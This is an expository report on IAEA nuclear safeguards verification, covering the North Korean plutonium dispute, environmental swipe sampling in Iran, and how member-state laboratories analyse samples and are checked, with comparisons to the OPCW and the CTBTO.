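The IAEA asked to take samples at both sites. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. Blix replied that military control did not exempt a site if the agency had reason to think it was relevant to safeguards, and offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets.

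On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection. The safeguards agreement allows the IAEA to ask for access beyond the usual places when the state's information is not adequate for it to do its job. The agency had never before used this procedure for an undeclared site. North Korea again refused, and the dispute then moved quickly:

- On 22 February the Board of Governors met in closed session and saw the laboratory findings and the photographs. Three days later it called for access to the two sites and asked Blix to report within a month. The Brookings authors say that, to win China's support, the resolution avoided requiring "special inspections" by name.
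- On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.
- On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and referred the case to the Security Council.
- On 11 May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations, according to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*.

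In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, but it still did not let inspectors into the two sites.

The order of events supports the IAEA's claim to independence. Inconsistencies had begun to emerge from its inspections in July 1992, before it received the photographs. Blix could therefore argue that he was looking for waste to match the declared plutonium and could not ignore pictures of what looked like waste stores. Without the samples, the photographs would have been an accusation by North Korea's main adversary. Inspectors would have known that waste was missing even without the photographs, but the photographs gave them a much better idea of where to look for it.

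North Korea could still point to American influence. Washington had made inspections a condition for talks, a strategy that the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* criticises as a misuse of the IAEA. That is a serious objection to how the United States handled the crisis, but it does not explain why the isotopes in the waste and the product differed.

### Grams or kilograms

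The measurements showed that the declaration was incomplete, but not how much plutonium it omitted, because isotope proportions are the same in a drop as in a full tank. Blix told the Security Council, "Whether there are grams or kilograms the analysis cannot tell."

IAEA inspectors considered two possibilities. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the Soviet research reactor than it had admitted, which would have breached the safeguards agreement but given it at most a few tens of grams of plutonium, an amount of little military importance. Or it might have removed many more rods from the 5-megawatt reactor, which could have given it several kilograms, possibly enough for a bomb.

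The samples supplied only part of Albright's estimate of the larger amount. Their plutonium-240 content indicated how much irradiation the fuel had received, and from that he calculated that each tonne contained 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium. To estimate how many tonnes North Korea had removed, he relied on US officials, who said that the reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989. That might have been long enough to unload between half and all of its 50-tonne core, or 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel containing 7 to 14 kg of plutonium. Some of the plutonium would have gone into the waste, so he estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg.

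The number of kilograms per tonne came from measurements, but the number of tonnes came from intelligence about how long the reactor had been shut. North Korea could have removed the fuel during the shutdown, but the shutdown did not prove that it had. North Korea insisted that almost all of the original core was still in the reactor.

The IAEA had a chance to test that claim in the spring of 1994, when North Korea began to unload the reactor. Inspectors wanted to choose a few hundred rods from known positions in the core and measure them later. The results would have helped show whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea said, or was a replacement. If it was the original core, the estimates of several kilograms of plutonium from that reactor would have been wrong.

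North Korea let inspectors watch but not select the rods. It offered to let them take samples once the rods were in a storage pond, but the IAEA declined because nobody could then have known which part of the core a rod came from. Any laboratory could have measured such rods accurately, but the measurements would not have answered the question. On 2 June the agency declared that the rapid unloading had made it impossible to select the rods it needed.

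The United States then negotiated a settlement that put limits on future production ahead of establishing what North Korea had already produced. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for two modern reactors and fuel oil. It did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its initial report until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which Fischer took to mean a delay of at least five years. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, US intelligence agencies later judged that North Korea had one or possibly two weapons from plutonium it had produced before 1992. At the end of 1995 the IAEA still could not verify that the initial report was complete.

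## Iran from 2003: swipe samples and the dispute over where particles came from

IAEA inspectors improvised swipe sampling in Iraq in 1991, and it surprised North Korea the next year. By 2003, when inspectors began to swipe surfaces in Iran, the technique was routine and governments knew what it could reveal. Iran renovated part of one building before letting inspectors take samples there. When laboratories still found highly enriched uranium, Iranian officials accepted that the particles were real but said the uranium had come from another country.

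### From cotton towels to a clean laboratory

Natural uranium contains about 0.72% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share and leaves behind depleted uranium, which contains less. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and bombs typically use about 90%. The IAEA classes uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched. A particle whose uranium-235 share is far from 0.72% is therefore a sign that uranium was enriched somewhere.

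In Iraq, bombing had damaged a nuclear facility so badly that inspectors could not take ordinary samples. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, they instead wiped items from the ruins with cotton towels, which picked up uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. Some of the uranium found in 1991 was so depleted that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. This method uses large magnets to separate isotopes, and nobody was known to be using it any more. David Donohue, who ran the IAEA's clean laboratory, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) that Iraq disclosed its enrichment programme after further inspections and analyses.

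Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski explain in *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards* that the method is based on the assumption that every nuclear process leaks a little, however well its builders seal it. To test whether the method would work elsewhere, IAEA staff then took samples in and around 12 nuclear facilities. They concluded that such samples could help show whether a site had undeclared work. The Board approved environmental sampling in 1995, and inspectors started collecting swipes in January 1996.

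The agency also needed a clean place to analyse the swipes. Chemists at Seibersdorf were handling uranium and plutonium by the gram, whereas instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram on a swipe, so a speck of dust from an ordinary sample could have ruined the result. The IAEA therefore built a separate clean laboratory there, commissioned it in December 1995 and installed the analytical equipment during 1996. Filters clean the air, and staff pass through air showers before they enter.

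Inspectors first took swipe samples at enrichment plants and in hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle highly radioactive material. They used the results to record what each facility's normal work left behind, so that they could recognise anything new. By mid-2001 they had collected about 2,000 samples from more than 100 facilities. In states with an additional protocol, they may also swipe locations that the state has not declared.

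### From the cloth to a single particle

Technicians in the clean laboratory pack the sampling kits and test the cloths to make sure they carry no uranium or plutonium. A standard kit, as Kuhn and colleagues describe it, holds seven cotton swipes in separate bags, two pairs of clean-room gloves, labels, outer bags and a form with instructions. One swipe is a control that is handled like the others but not used for sampling, so uranium on it would suggest contamination from the inspector or the packaging. Inspectors keep the kit with them before and after use. They usually swipe a larger area with several cloths, which gives the laboratories near-duplicate samples to compare.

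At Seibersdorf, staff give the swipe a code, as they do with other samples. They measure its gamma radiation without opening the bag, then use X-rays to look for uranium, which they can detect in amounts smaller than a millionth of a gram. These checks show how carefully the laboratory must handle the sample and which methods to use next.

In bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the whole swipe, add a spike and measure the isotopes in a mass spectrometer, much as they do with spent fuel. This can work with less than a billionth of a gram, but it gives only the average. If a cloth holds 999 particles of natural uranium and one equally large particle enriched to 90%, the average is 0.81%. That looks like barely enriched uranium and doesn't reveal the highly enriched particle.

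Secondary ion mass spectrometry measures the particles one by one. Analysts move them from the cloth to a small disk and fire a beam of ions at it, which knocks atoms off the particles. The instrument sorts these atoms by weight and makes one image for uranium-235 and another for uranium-238. Each particle appears as a bright spot, and comparing its brightness in the two images gives its enrichment. An automated run covers a few square millimetres and may measure several thousand uranium particles. For plutonium, analysts can use an electron microscope to find single particles and measure the americium in them, which gives the kind of date inspectors used in North Korea.

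### What one particle can and cannot show

A uranium particle one micrometre across weighs a few trillionths of a gram and contains roughly ten billion atoms. The instrument counts only some of them, so chance limits the accuracy. Suppose it counts 10,000 uranium atoms. If the uranium is natural, about 72 of them will be uranium-235, and the reading will be 0.72%, give or take 0.09 percentage points. If the uranium is enriched to 54%, the reading will be 54%, give or take half a percentage point. One particle can therefore show whether uranium is highly enriched, but telling natural uranium from slightly depleted uranium may take many particles.

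Measuring a particle's enrichment does not show where the enrichment took place. The particle may have settled during work in the room where it was found, or it may have come in on a machine, a box or a shoe. The measurement also does not show how much uranium was there, because a workshop that enriched several kilograms and one that only stored a contaminated component could leave identical particles.

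Uranium's age is also much harder to measure than plutonium's. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 with a half-life of about 245,000 years. If uranium-234 makes up half a per cent of the ten billion atoms, only about 140 uranium-234 atoms turn into thorium in a year. An instrument that detected one in a hundred of those thorium atoms would count only one or two.

Other isotopes can help narrow down where the particles came from. Uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron in a reactor without splitting, so a raised level suggests that somebody recovered uranium from used fuel and then enriched it. Analysts also look at the range of enrichment levels among the particles in a room and at which objects the particles were found on.

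A swipe can find no uranium even on a machine that has handled it. In December 2003 inspectors swiped two mass spectrometers at Karaj that Iran admitted having used to measure samples for its attempts to enrich uranium with lasers. They found no uranium particles.

### Enriched uranium in a plant that had not started

After press reports in August 2002, the IAEA began asking Iran about secret enrichment work. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz. The plants would use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes. Iranian officials said their scientists had begun the research in 1997 with published information and computer models, and had not tested any centrifuge with nuclear material.

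Inspectors sampled the chemical traps that catch uranium in the gas lines of the smaller Natanz plant. The IAEA (2003) reported that it had told Iran on 11 June that the samples contained highly enriched particles. Some were about 54% uranium-235. Iran first put uranium gas into a centrifuge at the plant on 25 June, so the plant could not have produced the particles. The finding became public in late August, when RFE/RL (2003) reported on a leaked IAEA document. Iran denied having enriched the uranium and attributed the particles to contaminated imported centrifuge parts.

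That explanation undermined Iran's claim to have developed the technology by itself. IAEA experts had already concluded that nobody could have reached the level seen at Natanz with published information and simulations alone. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) describes how Iran changed its account in August, saying that it had decided on a centrifuge programme in 1985 and obtained drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. Iran had also received parts for 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s.

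Samples from a Tehran laboratory's waste also led to an admission that month. They contained signs of depleted uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used to make uranium gas. Iran had denied making the compound, but then admitted that its scientists had made it from imported uranium that Iran had declared in 1998 as lost during processing.

The most contested place was the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, where Iran had tested centrifuges. Iran refused to let inspectors take samples there in March 2003. By the time it allowed sampling in August, it had renovated one of the buildings and removed the equipment, but the samples still contained enriched uranium particles. In October Iran admitted having tested centrifuges with uranium gas there in 1999 and 2002. It had earlier hidden the tests by saying that the gas had escaped through leaking valves.

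But removing the equipment did lasting harm to the investigation. If inspectors had swiped the machines where they stood, they might have learned which machines carried which particles. After the renovation, they had to work out how the particles in the rooms related to equipment that was now in other buildings or towns.

### Comparing the particles with the supplier's

By November 2004 inspectors had taken about 300 samples from places where Iran said that it had made, used or stored centrifuge parts. Here are the main results, with the explanation that each one favours:

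| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, while Iranian-made parts carried mostly low-enriched uranium | The highly enriched uranium arrived with the imports |
| Many particles of about 54% were on imported parts and on rotors assembled from them | The same |
| Samples from stored imported parts and from the workshop had enrichments up to about 70%, but practically no depleted uranium | Somebody had enriched the uranium elsewhere |
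| Particles of about 36% were mainly in one room of the workshop and on machines moved from it | A separate source, or undeclared work |
| Many particles had more uranium-236 than normal, and so did some of the supplier state's, but at a different level | Similar feed material, though not a clear match |

The lack of depleted uranium is strong evidence that the particles came from abroad, because enrichment produces so much of it. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, a plant that makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 54% from natural uranium leaves about 130 kg of depleted uranium. A centrifuge from the upper stages of a foreign plant would have handled only enriched gas.

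Low-enriched particles on the Iranian-made parts were harder to explain, since those parts had never been abroad. The IAEA thought Iranian staff might have checked imported and Iranian-made parts on the same quality-control equipment, transferring the uranium from one to the other.

The agency concluded that the data tended "on balance" to support Iran's account of much of the contamination. It kept three other explanations open: undeclared enrichment in Iran, undeclared imports of enriched uranium, and contaminated equipment from an unknown supplier. Data from the supplier state suggested that some of the highly enriched particles had not come from there. The IAEA did not want to rely on that state's measurements, and asked to take samples there and analyse them itself.

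The supplier was Pakistan, where the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had run a network that sold centrifuge technology. Pakistan is outside the NPT and does not have to admit inspectors to its weapons plants. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), it refused inspectors access and at first resisted handing over samples. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that in May 2005 Pakistan sent centrifuge parts to Vienna so that the IAEA could compare the particles on them with those from Iran.

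Pakistan therefore controlled the sampling. If it had wanted to hide a link, it could have sent clean parts, so a failure to match would have been weak evidence against one. Faking a match would have been much harder, because Pakistan would have had to reproduce the isotopes in particles that inspectors had collected in Iran.

In August 2005 an unnamed Western diplomat confirmed that tests had traced the highly enriched particles to imported equipment, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Tests Support Iran's Claims on Uranium* (2005). The United States had alleged that Iran made the material. The IAEA's conclusion favoured a government with a record of deceiving the agency and contradicted one of the agency's two largest funders.

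Pakistan's own uranium did not match all the particles. Radio Farda, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the particles enriched to 54% came from Pakistan's weapons programme, but that those enriched to 36% came from Russian equipment. Pakistan might have bought this equipment second-hand before Khan sold it on to Iran. That would explain the mismatch, though it rests on an inference that only Russia was making uranium of that type. In early 2006 the IAEA (2006) was still looking for the source of the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones.

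### Sites that Iran had cleared

In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took swipe samples at three sites where Iran had declared no nuclear work. PBS's *Iran increases stock of near weapons-grade uranium, UN nuclear agency says* reports that in 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations about a secret nuclear warehouse in Tehran. Inspectors visited that site, Turquzabad, in 2019, and two others, Varamin and one the IAEA calls "Marivan", in 2020. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors found uranium particles that could only have come from human activity at all three.

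In November 2024 the Board requested a full assessment, which the IAEA delivered on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) summarise its findings site by site in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. They are critics of Iran who wanted the Board to refer the country to the Security Council, and they describe its past work more bluntly than the IAEA does.

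Iran levelled Lavisan-Shian, a headquarters of its former weapons programme, in late 2003 and early 2004. Inspectors gained access in June 2004, but Albright and colleagues write that the clearing left nothing useful to sample and that Iran refused access to the rubble. The IAEA relied on other information to assess that in 2003 staff there had drilled and processed natural uranium metal at least twice to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. The metal probably came from about 10 kg that scientists at a Tehran laboratory had produced and not declared. The agency could not tell whether any of it was still missing.

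The IAEA concluded that Iran had run a small secret uranium conversion plant at Varamin. Conversion turns uranium into other chemical forms, such as the gas that centrifuges use. Inspectors still found particles there 16 years after Iran cleaned out the plant in 2003 and 2004. Iran said the site had produced sodium sulphate, but the IAEA found no trace of it.

The IAEA assessed that Iran stored equipment and nuclear material from Varamin and the Tehran laboratory at Turquzabad between 2009 and 2018. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, pointed out that commercial satellite images showed Iran emptying the site from the summer of 2018. Inspectors first visited in February 2019. Iran International reported that the particles there included processed natural uranium. Such particles have the same 0.72% enrichment as ore, so analysts need other evidence, such as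 their chemical form, to tell them from ore.

The three samplings gave the IAEA its own evidence for claims from Israel, Iran's main enemy. Inspectors did not have to trust an Israeli document about uranium equipment stored at Turquzabad once a laboratory had found uranium there. They had no such check at Lavisan-Shian, so Iran could more easily argue that the whole case rested on forgeries.

But the inspectors needed the tip to know where to swipe. The IAEA has looked at searching whole regions instead. Kuhn and colleagues describe a 1999 study of the distance from which instruments could detect a hidden plant producing 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. Air sampling looked most promising, but even under the best conditions the cost could be high, and the Board would first have to approve the procedures.

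In its May 2025 report, the IAEA concluded that Varamin, Lavisan-Shian and Marivan had belonged to an undeclared "structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s. It found no credible sign of such a programme continuing, a point that the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* emphasises. Iran objected that in 2015 the Board had closed its inquiry into past weapons work. The association finds this unconvincing, because the IAEA still has to account for nuclear material that Iran never declared, whatever its purpose. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

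### How far controls can answer the objection

Iran has used the fact that particles travel to make two different arguments. In 2003 it said that particles had arrived on imported machines, and the IAEA later largely agreed. Iran replied to the May 2025 report in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA circulated. It said there that sabotage was the most likely reason for the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin. A critic may ask why any particle should count as evidence if it could have come from elsewhere.

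The IAEA can partly answer this dispute by showing that a particle really was on the surface. The control swipe guards against a dirty kit or a careless inspector. The clean laboratory sends blank and deliberately contaminated swipes to other laboratories along with the real ones, without telling the analysts which are which. This reveals whether a laboratory reports uranium that is not there or misses uranium that is. Member states run the laboratories that analyse most swipes, so the test also offers some protection against bias.

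Analysis in a second laboratory makes error much less likely. If each laboratory wrongly reported enriched uranium on one swipe in 200, both would make that mistake on only one in 40,000, provided that their errors were independent. A second analysis does not help if the inspector contaminated all the cloths before they were divided. So evaluators who see a discrepancy may ask for new samples, as well as having the laboratory recheck its work and having archived swipes analysed.

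These checks cannot explain how a genuine particle reached the surface. In the centrifuge case, finding out took hundreds of samples from many places, and then parts from Pakistan. Particles on one rotor could have had many origins, but across the samples the agency could see that highly enriched uranium kept appearing on imported parts.

The pattern of particles counts against the sabotage claim. Saboteurs would have had to plant man-made uranium at two sites and match the particles at Turquzabad to those at the Tehran laboratory, where the agency says it found the same signature. A foreign intelligence service might manage that, but Iran's security authorities had found only what they called clues. Iran complained that it had received no information about the matching particles before the report came out, which has some merit as a complaint if true. In June 2025 Director General Rafael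 Grossi told the Board that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the particles, according to *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* (Global Issues, 2025).

His statement was a judgement about Iran's explanations, not a measurement. Neither Iran nor the agency has yet explained where some of the particles came from. In its reply, Iran mentions uranium enriched to as much as 18%. It says that the agency has no assessment of that uranium's origin and that Iran does not know the origin either, unless saboteurs put it there.

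## Laboratories that member states run for the inspectors

Seibersdorf, the IAEA's own laboratory, can analyse no more than a fifth of the environmental samples, so when a government disputes a swipe result, the agency usually has to defend a measurement made by another government's laboratory. Inspectors collect about 600 environmental samples a year, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, by agency staff members Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024). Seibersdorf can therefore take at most about 120, and national laboratories have to analyse the rest. Seibersdorf also analyses nearly all the nuclear material samples, but it still handles only a little over half of the roughly 1,000 samples of all kinds.

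Cost partly explains this division. To analyse more swipes itself, the IAEA would have to pay for more clean rooms, instruments and specialists. Member states run and pay for the network's other laboratories, so the agency gets their results "at nominal cost" (Kuno, Vogt and colleagues, *Accomplishing the Mission*, 2018).

In Britain, the government pays for this work. In August 2026 the energy ministry gave the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory (UKNNL) a contract for £10.5 million over three and a half years, with an option to extend it, according to UKNNL (2026). That is £3 million a year for the whole British safeguards programme, of which sample analysis is only one part. The laboratory also trains IAEA inspectors, develops instruments and places British specialists inside the agency in Vienna, according to UKNNL's *Recognised on the World Stage* (2026).

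### Which governments run the laboratories

In August 2025 the IAEA counted 26 qualified laboratories in the network, up from 23 in 2018 and 25 in 2024. They are in the European Commission and 13 states: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The list includes all five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, but not the four other nuclear-armed states (India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan) or Iran. Brazil has the only laboratory in Latin America, and there are none in Africa or the Middle East.

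The United States has the largest share. *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, from Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina, reports that seven American laboratories have qualified. Six belong to the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, and one belongs to the armed forces. One of Britain's two laboratories is at Aldermaston, where the Atomic Weapons Establishment designs and builds British warheads. States with nuclear weapons have had to learn to measure tiny traces of uranium and plutonium, partly to study other countries' bomb tests, so it makes sense that the IAEA turns to them.

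Only some of the 26 laboratories can analyse swipes. The IAEA qualifies each laboratory for one or more of five kinds of work: environmental samples such as swipes, nuclear material, detailed characterisation of materials, heavy water, and supply of reference materials and other quality control. Savannah River joined the network in 2016. By March 2023 it had qualified for nuclear material and reference materials, but not for environmental samples.

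Having rival governments in the network can make its results more credible. If an American laboratory and a Russian one report the same result for a sample, few people will believe that the two governments conspired to produce it. Russia was still in the network in 2025, three years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the arrangement has survived a severe breakdown in relations. But outsiders cannot easily tell how often the IAEA uses rivals to check each other. In its 1993 report on North Korea, for example, it did not name the laboratories behind its findings.

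### How the agency checks a laboratory it does not own

The IAEA decides which laboratory receives each sample, so it can keep a state's samples away from that state's own laboratories. It also codes the samples, hides control swipes among them, and checks the whole process, from training inspectors in correct sampling to reporting the results, as Kuno and colleagues describe.

The agency also regularly compares laboratories by having each one measure material whose composition the organisers know. Suppose the uranium is enriched to 3.00% and a laboratory reports 3.06%, with a claimed uncertainty of 0.01 percentage points. The error is six times the claimed uncertainty, so either the instrument has a bias or the laboratory has understated its uncertainty. The exercises cover the main techniques and include some laboratories outside the network.

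Laboratories also need reference materials to calibrate their instruments. For particle analysis, Savannah River makes particles about a micrometre across that contain precisely known amounts of uranium and plutonium. A uranium solution of known concentration is not enough, because an analyst could measure it correctly and still make mistakes in finding and measuring single particles.

Only three programmes have qualified to make these particles for the IAEA. This is a weak point, because a mistake in the reference material can spread. If ten laboratories calibrated their instruments with the same mislabelled particles, all ten would be wrong in the same direction, and a comparison using the same batch would not reveal the mistake. Checking the instruments against particles from another producer could reveal it.

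A new laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify. That slows the growth of the network but gives the agency time to check whether the laboratory's results are reliable before using them in a dispute.

### What a dishonest laboratory could hide

The inspected operator has no part in this process, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the governments that run the laboratories may still have an interest in the result. A government might want to protect an ally by hiding a particle of highly enriched uranium, or to damage an enemy by falsely reporting one.

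Coding makes both harder, since analysts who do not know where a swipe came from cannot tell whom a false result would help. But a sample's contents can hint at its origin. Some of the particles found in Iran were about 36% uranium-235, an unusual level that reportedly pointed to Russian equipment. A government with secret information about other countries' enrichment plants might recognise such uranium despite the code. Coding therefore protects routine samples better than the unusual ones most likely to cause a dispute.

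Control swipes have a similar limitation, because a laboratory that recognises a single real sample and lies only about that one passes every control. They are better at catching a laboratory that lies more often. Suppose that each year the IAEA sends a laboratory five swipes carrying highly enriched particles, hidden among its ordinary samples. If the laboratory hides the particles on every swipe, it fails all five tests. If it hides them on one swipe in five, chosen at random, it has a 33% chance of passing all the tests in a year (0.8 to the fifth power), but only about a 4% chance of passing them all three years in a row.

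The IAEA could catch that lie by having another laboratory analyse a second cloth from the same surface. How well this works depends on how many particles there are. If they land on the cloths at random, with an average of n per cloth, the chance that a cloth has none is e⁻ⁿ:

| Average number of highly enriched particles per cloth | Chance that the second cloth has none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
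| 5 | 0.7% |

If one laboratory finds five such particles and the other finds none, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. A second analysis is least useful when the first laboratory has found only a trace, such as a single particle, because the second may then find none even if both are telling the truth.

Inventing a highly enriched particle is riskier for a laboratory than hiding one, because the laboratory should still have any particle it reports on a disk, and the IAEA can ask to have it measured again elsewhere. If the laboratory hides a particle, it reports an ordinary result, which gives the agency no reason to follow up. The agency might still find out later from another cloth or an archived one.

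None of this shows that any laboratory has cheated. The agency's conclusion about Iran's centrifuge parts contradicted Washington, which is the best evidence that the United States does not control the results. But this is only one case, and the American laboratories may not have analysed the decisive samples.

A government can influence its laboratory's work without falsifying anything, by giving the laboratory other priorities, letting its equipment grow old or stopping its funding. The IAEA can ask for more capacity but cannot order a national laboratory to provide it, and an AI inspectorate that relied on national AI institutes would be in the same position. The five recognised nuclear powers run many of the laboratories, yet they accept safeguards only voluntarily and on facilities they choose to offer. This makes them less likely to have to analyse samples from their own secret sites,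 but it also means that states largely exempt from inspection run some of the most important laboratories.

### More samples than the network can handle

The number of environmental samples rose from about 300 to about 600 a year over a decade, while very few laboratories joined the network. Balsley and colleagues report that the average sample took a month longer to process in 2024 than in 2019, mainly because the existing laboratories could not work faster.

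A small shortfall can cause such a delay. At 600 samples a year, an extra month means about 50 more samples in the system at any time. The backlog would have grown by that amount if the laboratories had finished ten fewer samples than they received in each of the five years from 2019 to 2024. If samples keep arriving faster than the laboratories can finish them, the delay will keep growing.

A month can matter a great deal in an investigation, because inspectors may need the first results before they know which room to swipe next, and the inspected state knows where they have already been. Iran used a five-month delay to clear the Kalaye workshop before inspectors could sample it. Slow laboratories could give a state similar opportunities even if it never refused access.

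The network has coped with sudden demand before. Kuno and colleagues give the example of December 2015, when many more samples arrived shortly before the nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers took effect. But laboratories already behind with routine samples have less capacity for another surge. They can analyse urgent samples first, but then the others wait longer.

The IAEA depends on member states to add capacity. It can ask existing laboratories to take more samples or look for new laboratories, especially for uranium particles and the bulk analysis of whole swipes. If the number of samples keeps growing at the rate of the past decade, inspectors will collect about 690 a year in two years' time and 850 in five. The workload may therefore be 15% to 40% larger by the time a new laboratory qualifies than when it applied. The agency has to plan for demand several years ahead,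 rather than recruit one laboratory whenever the queue becomes too long.

The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still lists the laboratory network's capacity among the 17 capabilities that most need outside support, including the replacement of critical instruments at laboratories already in the network. Quality control for particle analysis is also on the list. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* includes coordination of the laboratories among 26 plans that need extrabudgetary contributions, which states give voluntarily on top of their assessed share of the regular budget.

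### How chemical weapons inspectors use national laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. Its inspectors also depend on national laboratories, but the OPCW divides the work differently from the IAEA. The OPCW's own laboratory prepares samples and checks the quality of the analysis. National laboratories that the OPCW has designated analyse the samples sent off site.

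The convention sets much of the procedure. Staff of the inspected plant normally take the sample at the inspectors' request and in their presence, much as operators do at a reprocessing plant. The inspected state may keep a portion of each sample. If possible, inspectors analyse samples on site with their own equipment. If they send samples elsewhere, at least two designated laboratories must analyse them and return any unused material.

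The OPCW laboratory splits the original sample and sends a portion to each designated laboratory. It also sends each one a blank, which contains none of the chemicals in question, and a control, to which its chemists have added a known substance. The designated laboratories do not know which vial is which. The OPCW relies on a finding only if the laboratories agree.

Requiring two laboratories to agree, like analyzing a swipe a second time, makes false accusations much rarer but misses more real cases. Suppose each laboratory misses a chemical in 5% of contaminated samples. If their errors are independent, at least one of them will miss it in almost 10%. Requiring agreement is sensible if the result may be used to accuse a government of poisoning people. For an early warning of secret nuclear work, it would be better to treat a positive result from one laboratory as a reason to collect more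 samples.

The IAEA also could not apply the rule to swipes unchanged. Chemists can mix a liquid thoroughly before splitting it, so each laboratory receives almost the same material, but they cannot split a single uranium particle between two cloths. Two honest laboratories may therefore disagree about a swipe even if neither has made a mistake.

To become a designated laboratory, an institute must have accredited quality procedures and do well in proficiency tests, which the OPCW normally runs twice a year. Participants receive samples such as soil, water or organic liquid and have 15 days to identify any traces of chemicals relevant to the convention, without being told which ones to look for. They must support each identification with results from at least two different techniques.

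In the OPCW's tests, a laboratory that identifies every chemical earns an A, and one that misses a single chemical usually earns a B. A laboratory that reports a relevant chemical that is not in the sample fails. To be designated, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its three most recent tests. It must keep taking the tests afterwards, and the OPCW can suspend it if its results get worse. These rules are clearer to outsiders than the IAEA's qualification process, which takes two to five years, and they make it harder to keep a weak laboratory in the network for political reasons.

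The Salisbury poisoning showed the value of control samples and how easily people can misrepresent them. In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter were poisoned with a nerve agent in the English city. A British government laboratory identified the agent, and Britain, which blamed Russia, asked the OPCW to check the result. OPCW staff collected their own samples, four designated laboratories analysed them, and the organisation confirmed the British identification.

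Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that a Swiss laboratory had found signs of a different chemical, an incapacitating agent called BZ. The OPCW replied that its own chemists had put a substance used to make BZ into the control sample to test the laboratories. The Swiss result therefore showed that the analysts had done their work properly, but gave no information about what had poisoned the Skripals.

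Only the OPCW could settle the matter, because staff at its own laboratory had prepared the vials and knew what was in each. If a British or Russian laboratory had prepared them, people would have had to decide which government to trust. Even an inspectorate that contracts out almost all its measurements can need its own laboratory, with chemists skilled enough to prepare the tests and judge the results.

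In May 2023 the OPCW opened the Centre for Chemistry and Technology outside The Hague to replace its old laboratory and equipment store. It cost about €34 million, most of which came from voluntary contributions by member states and the European Union. That figure does not include what governments spend on the designated laboratories, which also analyse samples for the OPCW.

The Vienna-based organisation that monitors for nuclear tests pays its outside laboratories directly. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, provides for 16 laboratories to analyse samples from a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Wernsperger, Gohla and Hermanspahn explain that the organisation certifies these laboratories and pays them a fee for each service, and that they provide an independent report and an expert assessment in return. A paying customer can write deadlines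 into a contract and withhold payment if the results arrive late. The IAEA has less leverage over laboratories that work for it almost for free, but to gain that leverage it would have to budget for the analysis of at least 480 environmental samples a year.

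## The 2009–2015 rebuilding and who pays for the laboratories

National laboratories charge the IAEA almost nothing to analyse samples, but the agency has to pay for its own laboratories at Seibersdorf. It rebuilt them between 2009 and 2015, mostly with voluntary contributions from governments, in a project called Enhancing Capabilities of the Safeguards Analytical Services (ECAS). *Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services* (Kuno, Claude and colleagues, 2016) calls ECAS the largest capital investment in the agency's history.

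### Why the old building had to go

By 2009, chemists at Seibersdorf were measuring plutonium in a building more than 30 years old. When Yukiya Amano, then Director General, broke ground for its replacement, he said the old building no longer met the agency's needs, according to the IAEA's text of his speech. Staff were doing related work in several separate buildings. He also promised that the new site would fully comply with the agency's safety requirements and its latest physical protection guidelines, which suggests that the old one did not.

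An accident, which Amano did not mention in his speech, had also strengthened the case for a new laboratory. In August 2008 pressure built up in a small sealed sample bottle in a storage safe, and plutonium contaminated the storage room. Nobody was working there at the time, and the IAEA said that no radioactivity had escaped from the building.

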